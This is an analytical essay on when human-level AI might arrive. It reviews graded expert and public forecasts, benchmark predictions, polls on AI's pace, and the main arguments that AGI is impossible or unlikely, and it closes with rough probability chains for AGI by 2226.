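Some recent predictions have also been too early. A second Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is about a system that must, among other things, answer the mathematics section of an American college entrance test from a picture and explore every room of an old video game. The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026. The forecast had moved to December 2026 by late 2024, and was September 2027 in the 2026 snapshot. Since AI can now do much harder mathematics, the delay may come from the requirement that one system pass every test and explain how it works.

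AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

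The only prediction that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a general rule, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be bolder than average. It also counts a prediction as a miss whether it comes true six months late or never.

### Predictions that were too late

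Most forecasts from the past two years have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

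If that pattern held for AGI, a late-2025 prediction of 2029 would mean it arrives between 2029 and 2037. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on predictions several years ahead.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. Todd, who was also on the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%.

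A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Few people had predicted such progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

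LEAP's own forecast on this was better. In August and September 2025, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Their median estimate was 60%. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so lower scores are better. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as a success, the median expert scores 0.16. The most confident quarter, who gave more than 81%, score below 0.04, and the least confident quarter, who gave less than 30%, score above 0.49. However, the median expert probably didn't expect a success within about a year.

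The panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test would be 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

In spring 2026, a survey asked forecasters how long the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts predicted 3.4 hours while superforecasters predicted 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth predicted by the end of the year had already happened.

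Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecast halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misread the early part of the curve. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and another doubling would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

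These errors are not independent, because mathematics, programming and time horizons all benefited from the same advances in AI systems. The missed forecasts are therefore closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### A group that predicted benchmarks well

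Not everyone was too slow. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's progress in a survey by the group AI Digest. They were mostly young AI professionals and followers of the group's newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
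| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. The revenue error came partly from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling in a year would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

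These forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored just as well as those who expected it earlier. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, which the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls a naive reading. Both groups could predict test scores for the coming year, but they disagreed about how far a high score takes AI toward doing every job, and one year of results cannot settle that.

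### What errors of timing mean over two centuries

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions, sometimes by a lot. If LEAP's experts are as wrong as Simon was, and everything takes three times as long as they expect, the 200 years to 2226 will bring only as much progress as they expect in the next 67 years, or by about 2093. Their implied probability of AGI by that year is about 76%. If everything takes four times as long, as in the chess prediction, the equivalent year is 2076 and the probability is about 66%. Errors this large would make any forecast for the 2050s useless, but AGI would still be likely within two centuries.

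When forecasters underestimate AI progress, correcting the error changes the two-century probability even less. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, 40% between then and 2100, 10% between 2100 and 2226, and 10% later or never. Suppose also that the surprises of 2025 and 2026 were twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as in the other cases. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of AGI by 2050 rises from 40% to 57%, but the two-century probability rises only from 90% to 93%.

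The part of the forecast that matters most over two centuries is the probability given to "never" or "not for hundreds of years", and the record of past forecasts can't be used to check it. Building AGI would disprove a prediction that it is impossible, but no amount of waiting can disprove a prediction that it will come eventually. Simon's timing was badly wrong, but that isn't evidence that what he predicted can't be done.

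Better forecasters may not help much in estimating the probability of human-level AI by 2226. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the near future, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how that success declines on less traditional questions. A forecast for 2226 is an extreme case, since no person or AI system has a record of predicting technology two centuries ahead.

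## What the public expects

Pollsters have asked ordinary people the same question, though most of them have never had to define AGI or forecast anything. The answers range from "within two years" to "never", and much of that range seems to come from how the question is worded. These answers are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but they help show whether voters might try to stop it.

### The survey that pointed to 2026

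Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports how likely 2,000 Americans thought high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey defined this as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person at each task (Centre for the Governance of AI, *High-level machine intelligence*). These tasks include asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask. As in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents were to ignore tasks reserved for people.

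| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer, all respondents | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Middle half of answers | 30% to 70% | 50% to 88% | 70% to 97% |
| Median answer, 195 people with a computer science or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers into an average curve, as the AI Impacts surveys do, and the curve reached 50% in 2026. They had not asked anyone about 2026, so the date comes from the shape of the fitted curves. They also left out the weights that pollsters use to make a sample match the population, because the weights caused problems in calculating the margin of error.

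AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the 50% date at 2061, 35 years later. Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in a 2018 study, where the median expert said 2061 and the median non-expert 2039. But Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

The researchers in 2016 had also considered a harder target, the "every task" definition of HLMI. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap, because they thought the gap was too large and said a 2017 pilot using the researchers' definition had produced similar results. However, the pilot wording they give describes programs that complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". That is much easier than the researchers' standard, so the pilot does not show that the public would have given early dates for HLMI.

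Their definition includes physical work, and no machine in 2026 can clean houses, lay bricks and nurse patients better than an ordinary person, so the machines they predicted have not arrived. The predicted date looks much more accurate if we leave out physical work, because AI can already write software and read X-rays, which the median person cannot do.

A single outcome also cannot prove a 50% forecast wrong. A fairer test is which group's date turns out to be closer. The public's date will be closer if machines that meet the definition arrive before mid-2043. The researchers' date had already moved to 2047 by 2023, although they were still forecasting the harder target.

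### Newer polls that ask when or whether

A more recent American poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), ran from September 29 to October 5, 2025. In it, 2,000 adults answered the question "When do you think the following will be developed?", with choices from "already exists" to "never". One item was "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, such as scientific research, medicine and law.

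According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, calls the first figure a majority, though it is just under half. Respondents had read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it within months or even weeks. This may have led them to predict earlier dates.

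In the same poll, 75% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, 15% thought technical limits or the government would prevent it, and 10% were unsure. These answers are closer to the two-century question because they concern whether AI will reach that level rather than how soon.

A Swedish survey got nearly the opposite result. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI development would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". 28% said it would, and 72% said it would not, which appears as "never" in the published results.

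Those who did expect such machines disagreed about when they would come. About 13% of all respondents said within ten years, 10% said eleven to twenty, and 5% said more than twenty. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question resembles the one about full automation of labor, for which AI researchers also gave much later dates. The phrase "all types of jobs" may explain much of the public's doubt, since more people (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job.

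The Swedish question also offered only two answers, so a person who gives AGI a 40% chance would have to answer no. If the 28% who said yes give it a 90% chance on average, and the 72% who said no give it 30%, the average probability would be 47%.

Other polls fall between these two:

- In Britain, Public First (2024) found that 47% thought AI could reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. In the United States, Public First found that 55% thought it would.
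- The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021 to study attitudes toward AI, has asked Americans for dates. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, summarize the results as general intelligence, human-like AI and superintelligence all arriving within two to five years. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, respondents received no definitions of these terms, so nobody knows what they were picturing.
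- YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". No single answer attracted more than 30% of them. "Eventually" includes the next two centuries and everything after them.

### Polls about the pace of AI

Most polls in 2026 have asked about something else. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls:

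| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | AI companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27 | AI companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 77% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
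| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

None of these answers is a probability of AGI. Suppose Farah gives AGI a 5% chance of ever arriving but says AI is developing too fast because she expects ordinary software to take her job. George gives AGI a 95% chance by 2040 and says the pace is about right because he is looking forward to it. A pollster who treated concern as a forecast would wrongly conclude that Farah thinks AGI is more likely than George does.

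Some real respondents are like Farah. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would not require AGI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That gap may reflect views about regulation as much as technology.

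Other survey questions are closer to the subject of advanced AI but do not measure how likely people think it is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This does not show that they expect human-level AI, because people can worry about outcomes they consider unlikely, and a system can do harm without human-level ability. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but the question was about feelings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI's expected effects on 13 areas of life, from jobs to utility bills, but has no question about human-level AI.

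Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid asking about AGI. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team keeps technical language out of its questions because even a word like "data" can confuse someone who rarely uses a computer. A question about AGI needs either an unfamiliar term or a long explanation, and the explanation can influence the answer.

The polls about pace are more useful for estimating the chance that people forbid AGI, which is one reason it might not exist by 2226. They suggest that many Americans would accept limits on AI, but support for stopping altogether depends heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac found 30% support for a halt until someone could evaluate safety. A week earlier, CBS found 12% support for a halt with no end point. Neither pollster asked about a ban lasting generations, which could greatly change a two-century forecast.

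### Why public and expert dates differ

The dates people give can depend on how a survey defines human-level AI. People gave early dates when the standard was "almost all tasks" at the level of the median person, but mostly answered "never" when it was the harder "all types of jobs". People who receive no definition supply their own, and some may be thinking of the chatbots they already use.

People may also draw their expectations from fiction. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of the public's written answers to Pew's open-ended questions mentioned two movies. A film can make human-level AI seem close by making it easy to picture, or it can make it seem like fantasy. News coverage can also push expectations in either direction, since it includes company leaders who promise AGI in a few years and critics who call those promises hype.

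Another problem is that the same few values (30%, 50%, 70%, 88% and 97%) keep recurring in Zhang and Dafoe's results, which suggests that people chose from a short list of answers. Someone with no idea may pick the middle of the list for the first date, then something higher for each later date because the chance cannot fall. This would give roughly 50%, 70% and 88%, very close to the actual medians, even if the person had no view about AI. If the first date offered had been fifty years away, the same person might have said 50% for that. However, asking for probabilities at fixed dates does not always produce early forecasts. AI researchers who gave probabilities for fixed periods put HLMI later than those who named years.

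Respondents also have little reason to work this out carefully. Ordinary polls don't pay more for careful answers, and nobody will check them in 2068. This makes answers noisier and makes it easier for people to express hope or alarm instead of a considered estimate.

Knowing more about AI does not consistently make people more or less likely to expect human-level AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people with a technical degree gave a lower probability of human-level AI by 2068 than everyone else. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 86% of high scorers thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, the figure was 71%, and a quarter expected something to prevent it.

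### Whether the public now expects slower progress

In the older polls, the public expected human-level AI sooner than experts did. Recent panels seem to show the reverse. LEAP's public panel expects slower progress than its experts do, and Todd found that the public was among the groups that most underestimated the progress of the past 18 months. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) likewise reported that a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

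Public First asked the same question a year apart, and its figure fell from 56% to 55% in the United States and from 49% to 47% in Britain. These changes are too small for growing caution about AGI itself to explain a reversal. In late 2025, about half of Americans still expected expert-level AI within two years, far earlier than most researchers' forecasts for HLMI.

A better explanation is that the questions in the newer panels are more specific. In a YouGov poll of Americans, only 12% thought that in ten years AI would be better than professionals at caring for children or the elderly, and 16% said the same of therapy and complex ethical decisions. Yet 43% expected AI to be the most revolutionary technology of the next 100 years, ahead of the internet and the smartphone. People can apparently expect a lot from AI in general while doubting that it will do well in any job they can picture.

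Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In late 2024 the AIMS team gave its survey to 1,099 Americans from a nationally representative panel and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Pauketat and colleagues found that the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group was more educated and more familiar with AI, but adjusting for such traits did not reliably explain the differences in attitudes. Two polls taken in the same months can therefore disagree even if both samples look representative.

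The cleanest comparison gives researchers and the public identical questions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did this for a different milestone, AI that has experiences of its own. The median forecast in both groups gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2050, and the groups' forecasts did not differ significantly overall. Experts and the public therefore do not always differ in their forecasts, but they could still disagree about AGI, because building AI systems may give researchers no special insight into consciousness.

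The apparent reversal therefore probably reflects differences in questions and samples more than a change in opinion. Nobody has asked comparable groups of researchers and the public the same well-defined AGI question in both periods. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the shortage of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in research on public opinion.

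## Arguments for a very low probability, and the replies

Most of the forecasters cited on this subject give AGI a substantial chance of arriving, but a few think the chance is close to zero. Some of them argue that AGI is impossible, others that learning from data can't feasibly produce it, and others that it depends on too many separate steps all succeeding. War, societal collapse or a ban could also stop its development.

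### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. But anyone who knows that the system is consistent can see that the sentence is true. From this, the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in 1961 that the human mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas was right, nobody can build a computer with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

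The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in his book *Shadows of the Mind*. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restated what he considered its central version. Suppose F contains every method of proof that people could ever use, which he shortens to "I am F". A mathematician can then reason as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound (it proves only true things), because human methods of proof are sound.
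2. Let F′ be F with the extra statement "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. That is everything F′ contains, so F′ should have been able to prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that we know for certain that we are sound. He argued that any reasoner who is certain of being consistent will contradict itself, whether or not a computer could imitate it. If G is the sentence "I do not believe G", the reasoner can work out that believing G would make it inconsistent. Because it is certain of its consistency, it concludes that it does not believe G. But that is what G states, so the reasoner now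 believes G and has contradicted itself. Chalmers therefore thinks people may well be sound computational systems that cannot be certain of their own soundness.

Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner judges only statements that a particular computation never stops. G is not a statement of that kind. He described an imaginary reasoner that judges every such statement correctly and can consistently trust itself, but that reasoner is not a computer. For a computer, "I am consistent" *is* a statement that a particular computation never stops, so the difficulty returns. The argument therefore works only if human mathematicians have a certainty about their own reasoning that no computer could have. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust their methods, but it is doubtful that they have this kind of certainty.

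Even if Penrose is right, the consequences for HLMI are small, because no job requires a worker to recognize the Gödel sentence of her own mind. Penrose also thinks that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, but if so, people might still be able to build a machine that uses the same processes.

The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute his logic, since a computer can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. But they make mathematics an unpromising place to look for something computers can't do. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026) calls it undeniable that AI has solved major problems, and admits to not having believed it until late July 2026. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight and that the AI proofs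 have not done so. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but HLMI doesn't require insight.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a broader claim. They think it impossible, "and this means: not ever", to engineer a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow. Their argument has three main premises:

- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
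- Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
- The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. A new kind of mathematics could make AGI possible, but they think it would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg were right to rule out such an advance. Their second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

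In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes between saying that no known mathematics can model the brain and saying that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. Their example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable because a program that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop would lead to a contradiction. They offer no comparable proof about complex systems, and the opinion of two great physicists is not a substitute for one.

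Rapaport also rejects the first premise. To do what people do, a machine needs to produce similar results, but it need not use the same internal process. The results don't have to be perfect either. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete understanding of the world, so a machine might manage with an incomplete one too. Engineers also often build things whose behavior they can't fully predict.

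The most common reply to claims that human-level AI is impossible is that the human brain is a physical system and already has general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. The brain's example doesn't prove that engineers can get the same result from a computer. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of one, so intelligence can arise without such a model. Modern AI developers don't start from a model of the brain either. They train a network on data and often can't explain how the result works.

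Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Within a few years, GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test. Passing a short test is much easier than responding appropriately in "any given conversation", so the claim could still be literally true, but it has turned out to be a poor guide to what machines can do.

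Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, raises a related doubt when discussing machine consciousness. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, so a computer that rounds its numbers will eventually get the details wrong. A simulation of your brain would probably drift away from your actual thoughts. But so would an exact copy of you that drank a slightly different cup of coffee, and that copy would be just as intelligent as you.

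### Is learning from human data intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could handle large cases. It concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

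The argument concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She must then find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses appropriate behavior more often than random guessing would. If a tenth of the available behaviors are appropriate in a given situation, she needs to beat 10% by only a small margin. This low standard makes the result look strong, because real engineers need much better performance and work under worse conditions.

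The proof relies on Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Somebody supplies pairs of inputs and outputs and promises that either a short program predicts every output correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the pairs and check whether the resulting program beats a coin toss. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

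*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learns human behavior well might fail on those pairs and so not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are too hard to learn.

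Guerzhoy replaced "human behavior" with "labels for photographs" and left the mathematics unchanged, to show that something in the proof must be wrong. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

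A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their design suits natural images, and another design might suit human behavior.

Some human behavior is unlearnable. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. A defender of the proof could cite this, but people can't predict such messages either, and no employer needs a machine that can. Guerzhoy claims only that it remains an open question whether human behavior is feasible to learn.

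Even if the argument were repaired, it would apply only to learning from examples of what people do. Developers also use reinforcement learning, so other routes to AGI would remain.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, accept that AGI is possible and argue that it will not come soon. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked about AI able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost. They named ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones are met:

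| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
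| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The five technical conditions lower the estimate most, with a 1.1% chance that all are met, compared with a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment.

The argument that AI will learn some skills slowly is stronger than it might first appear. A computer can master Go quickly because it can simulate millions of games and always knows who won. Driving is harder to learn this way because simulations are imperfect and mistakes on real roads are expensive, so companies spent billions of dollars on a skill that teenagers learn in months. It's also hard to see how an AI could become an excellent swimming teacher by trial and error, since its errors could endanger children.

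In a long chain of conditions, slightly underestimating the probability of each one leads to a large underestimate of the result. Ten conditions at 60% each give 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. At 80% each they give 11%, and at 95% each they give 60%.

Critics objected that the chain leaves out alternative routes. Suppose AI could overcome slow learning in three independent ways: by learning from fewer examples, by pooling the experience of thousands of copies, or by automating AI research and using the results to improve its training. If each has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

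Success in one area can also make up for weakness in another, as when better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. One critic compared the chain to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring each of the five to be above average gives 1 in 32.

Ignoring correlation causes a similar error. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of ten conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and if it is slow, each has a 30% chance. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6%. The true figure is about 17%, because the conditions tend to be met or missed together. To get this figure by multiplying, we would have to raise the probability after each condition is met, from 60% to 75%, then 84%, and eventually to nearly 90%.

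Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had done this and had also considered parallel paths. Their figures are conditional, and some would otherwise have been far lower. So the method is valid, and the disagreement is about whether they raised the later figures enough. Their third condition is the most doubtful because it depends on a very high estimate of the computation needed for brain-like performance, even though AI systems already match people on many tasks with much less.

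Progress in 2026 makes the first three figures look too low, at least for work done on a computer. Raising them to 85%, 75% and 60% and keeping the rest gives a total of 4%, ten times the original. Derailment by regulation also looks more likely now, and cutting the chance of avoiding it from 70% to 50% lowers the total to just under 3%. These revisions are only guesses, but they show that the original conclusion no longer follows from moderate assumptions. A low probability for 2043 remains defensible under this demanding definition, because the robots it requires still don't exist.

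Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimate for AGI by 2043 does not imply a low probability over two centuries. They think the odds are much higher after 2043, and most of their conditions are about how soon AGI arrives. For example, a war that delays AGI from 2040 to 2060 counts as a failure in their estimate but makes no difference to a forecast for 2226.

### Collapse and prohibition

A catastrophe would prevent AGI from being built by 2226 only if it happened before anyone built AGI and civilization failed to recover in time. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a collapse severe enough to stop AI research, and a one-in-three chance that recovery then takes too long. The chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI by 2226 is then 10%.

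That 10% is a risk of about 1 in 1,900 per year if spread evenly over 200 years. For the chance of avoiding a lasting collapse for two centuries to be only 1%, the yearly risk would have to be 2.3%, which implies an even chance of collapse within about thirty years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2060, only a collapse before then could prevent it.

Current proposals to restrain AI mostly aim to delay it. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and that Altman said much the same. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, which would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence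 but can't prevent it.

A delay until 2040 uses up only 14 of the 200 years. Preventing AGI would take a ban that holds nearly everywhere for most of two centuries, through dozens of changes of government. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and that AGI would arrive twenty years after a breakdown. To prevent AGI by 2226, the ban would have to last 180 years, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 16%. If there is a 30% chance that countries adopt such a ban, the chance that it prevents AGI by 2226 is about 5%.

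The yearly risk of breakdown could rise or fall. Cheaper computers and better algorithms would bring AGI within reach of smaller groups, making a ban harder to enforce. But governments could get better at surveillance, or people could come to regard building AGI as unthinkable. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the ban would have an 84% chance of lasting long enough. A lasting ban is therefore a serious possibility, but it depends on a kind of political stability that is very hard to predict.

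### What a skeptic has to believe

These obstacles can be combined in a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose AGI has a 95% chance of being possible, civilization a 90% chance of avoiding a lasting interruption, and the work a 95% chance of escaping a lasting ban. Suppose also that, if all this goes well, two centuries have a 90% chance of being long enough. Then:

P(AGI by 2226) = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

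The inputs are illustrative, and this chain has the same weaknesses as a longer one. In particular, if AGI comes quickly, there is less time for a collapse or a ban to prevent it, so 73% may be too low. A skeptic who wants a total below 1% and changes only one factor has to make a drastic cut:

| Factor | Illustrative value | Value that brings the total down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | 95% | 1.3% |
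| No lasting interruption | 90% | 1.2% |
| No lasting ban | 95% | 1.3% |
| Two centuries are enough | 90% | 1.2% |

The skeptic could also be equally pessimistic about all four factors, but each would then have to fall to about 32%. That would mean believing that AGI is probably impossible, that civilization would probably collapse even if AGI were possible, that governments would probably ban the work even if civilization survived, and that two hundred years would probably be too short even without a ban.

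The first factor is the most natural one to lower, because a sound proof that AGI is impossible would by itself justify near-certainty that it will not arrive. But someone who is 90% confident that Landgrebe and Smith are right, and accepts the other three values, should still give AGI a 7.7% chance. To get below 1%, they would need to be nearly 99% confident in an argument that experts dispute. Lowering the time factor could also bring the estimate below 1%, but that would require a first-trial probability far below the range Davidson thought defensible.

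### Does uncertainty set a minimum?

Some people think nobody can justify so low a probability. One argument for AI safety work is that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away, so people should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. If someone gave the same 1% to every five-year period, the total over two centuries would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

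Skeptics reply that any particular revolutionary technology is unlikely to be invented in a given decade, so the probability of human-level AI in the next few years should start far below 1% and rise only with strong evidence. They don't think current systems provide that evidence, because these systems still can't identify the skills they lack and learn them efficiently. They also discount AI companies' predictions as self-interested.

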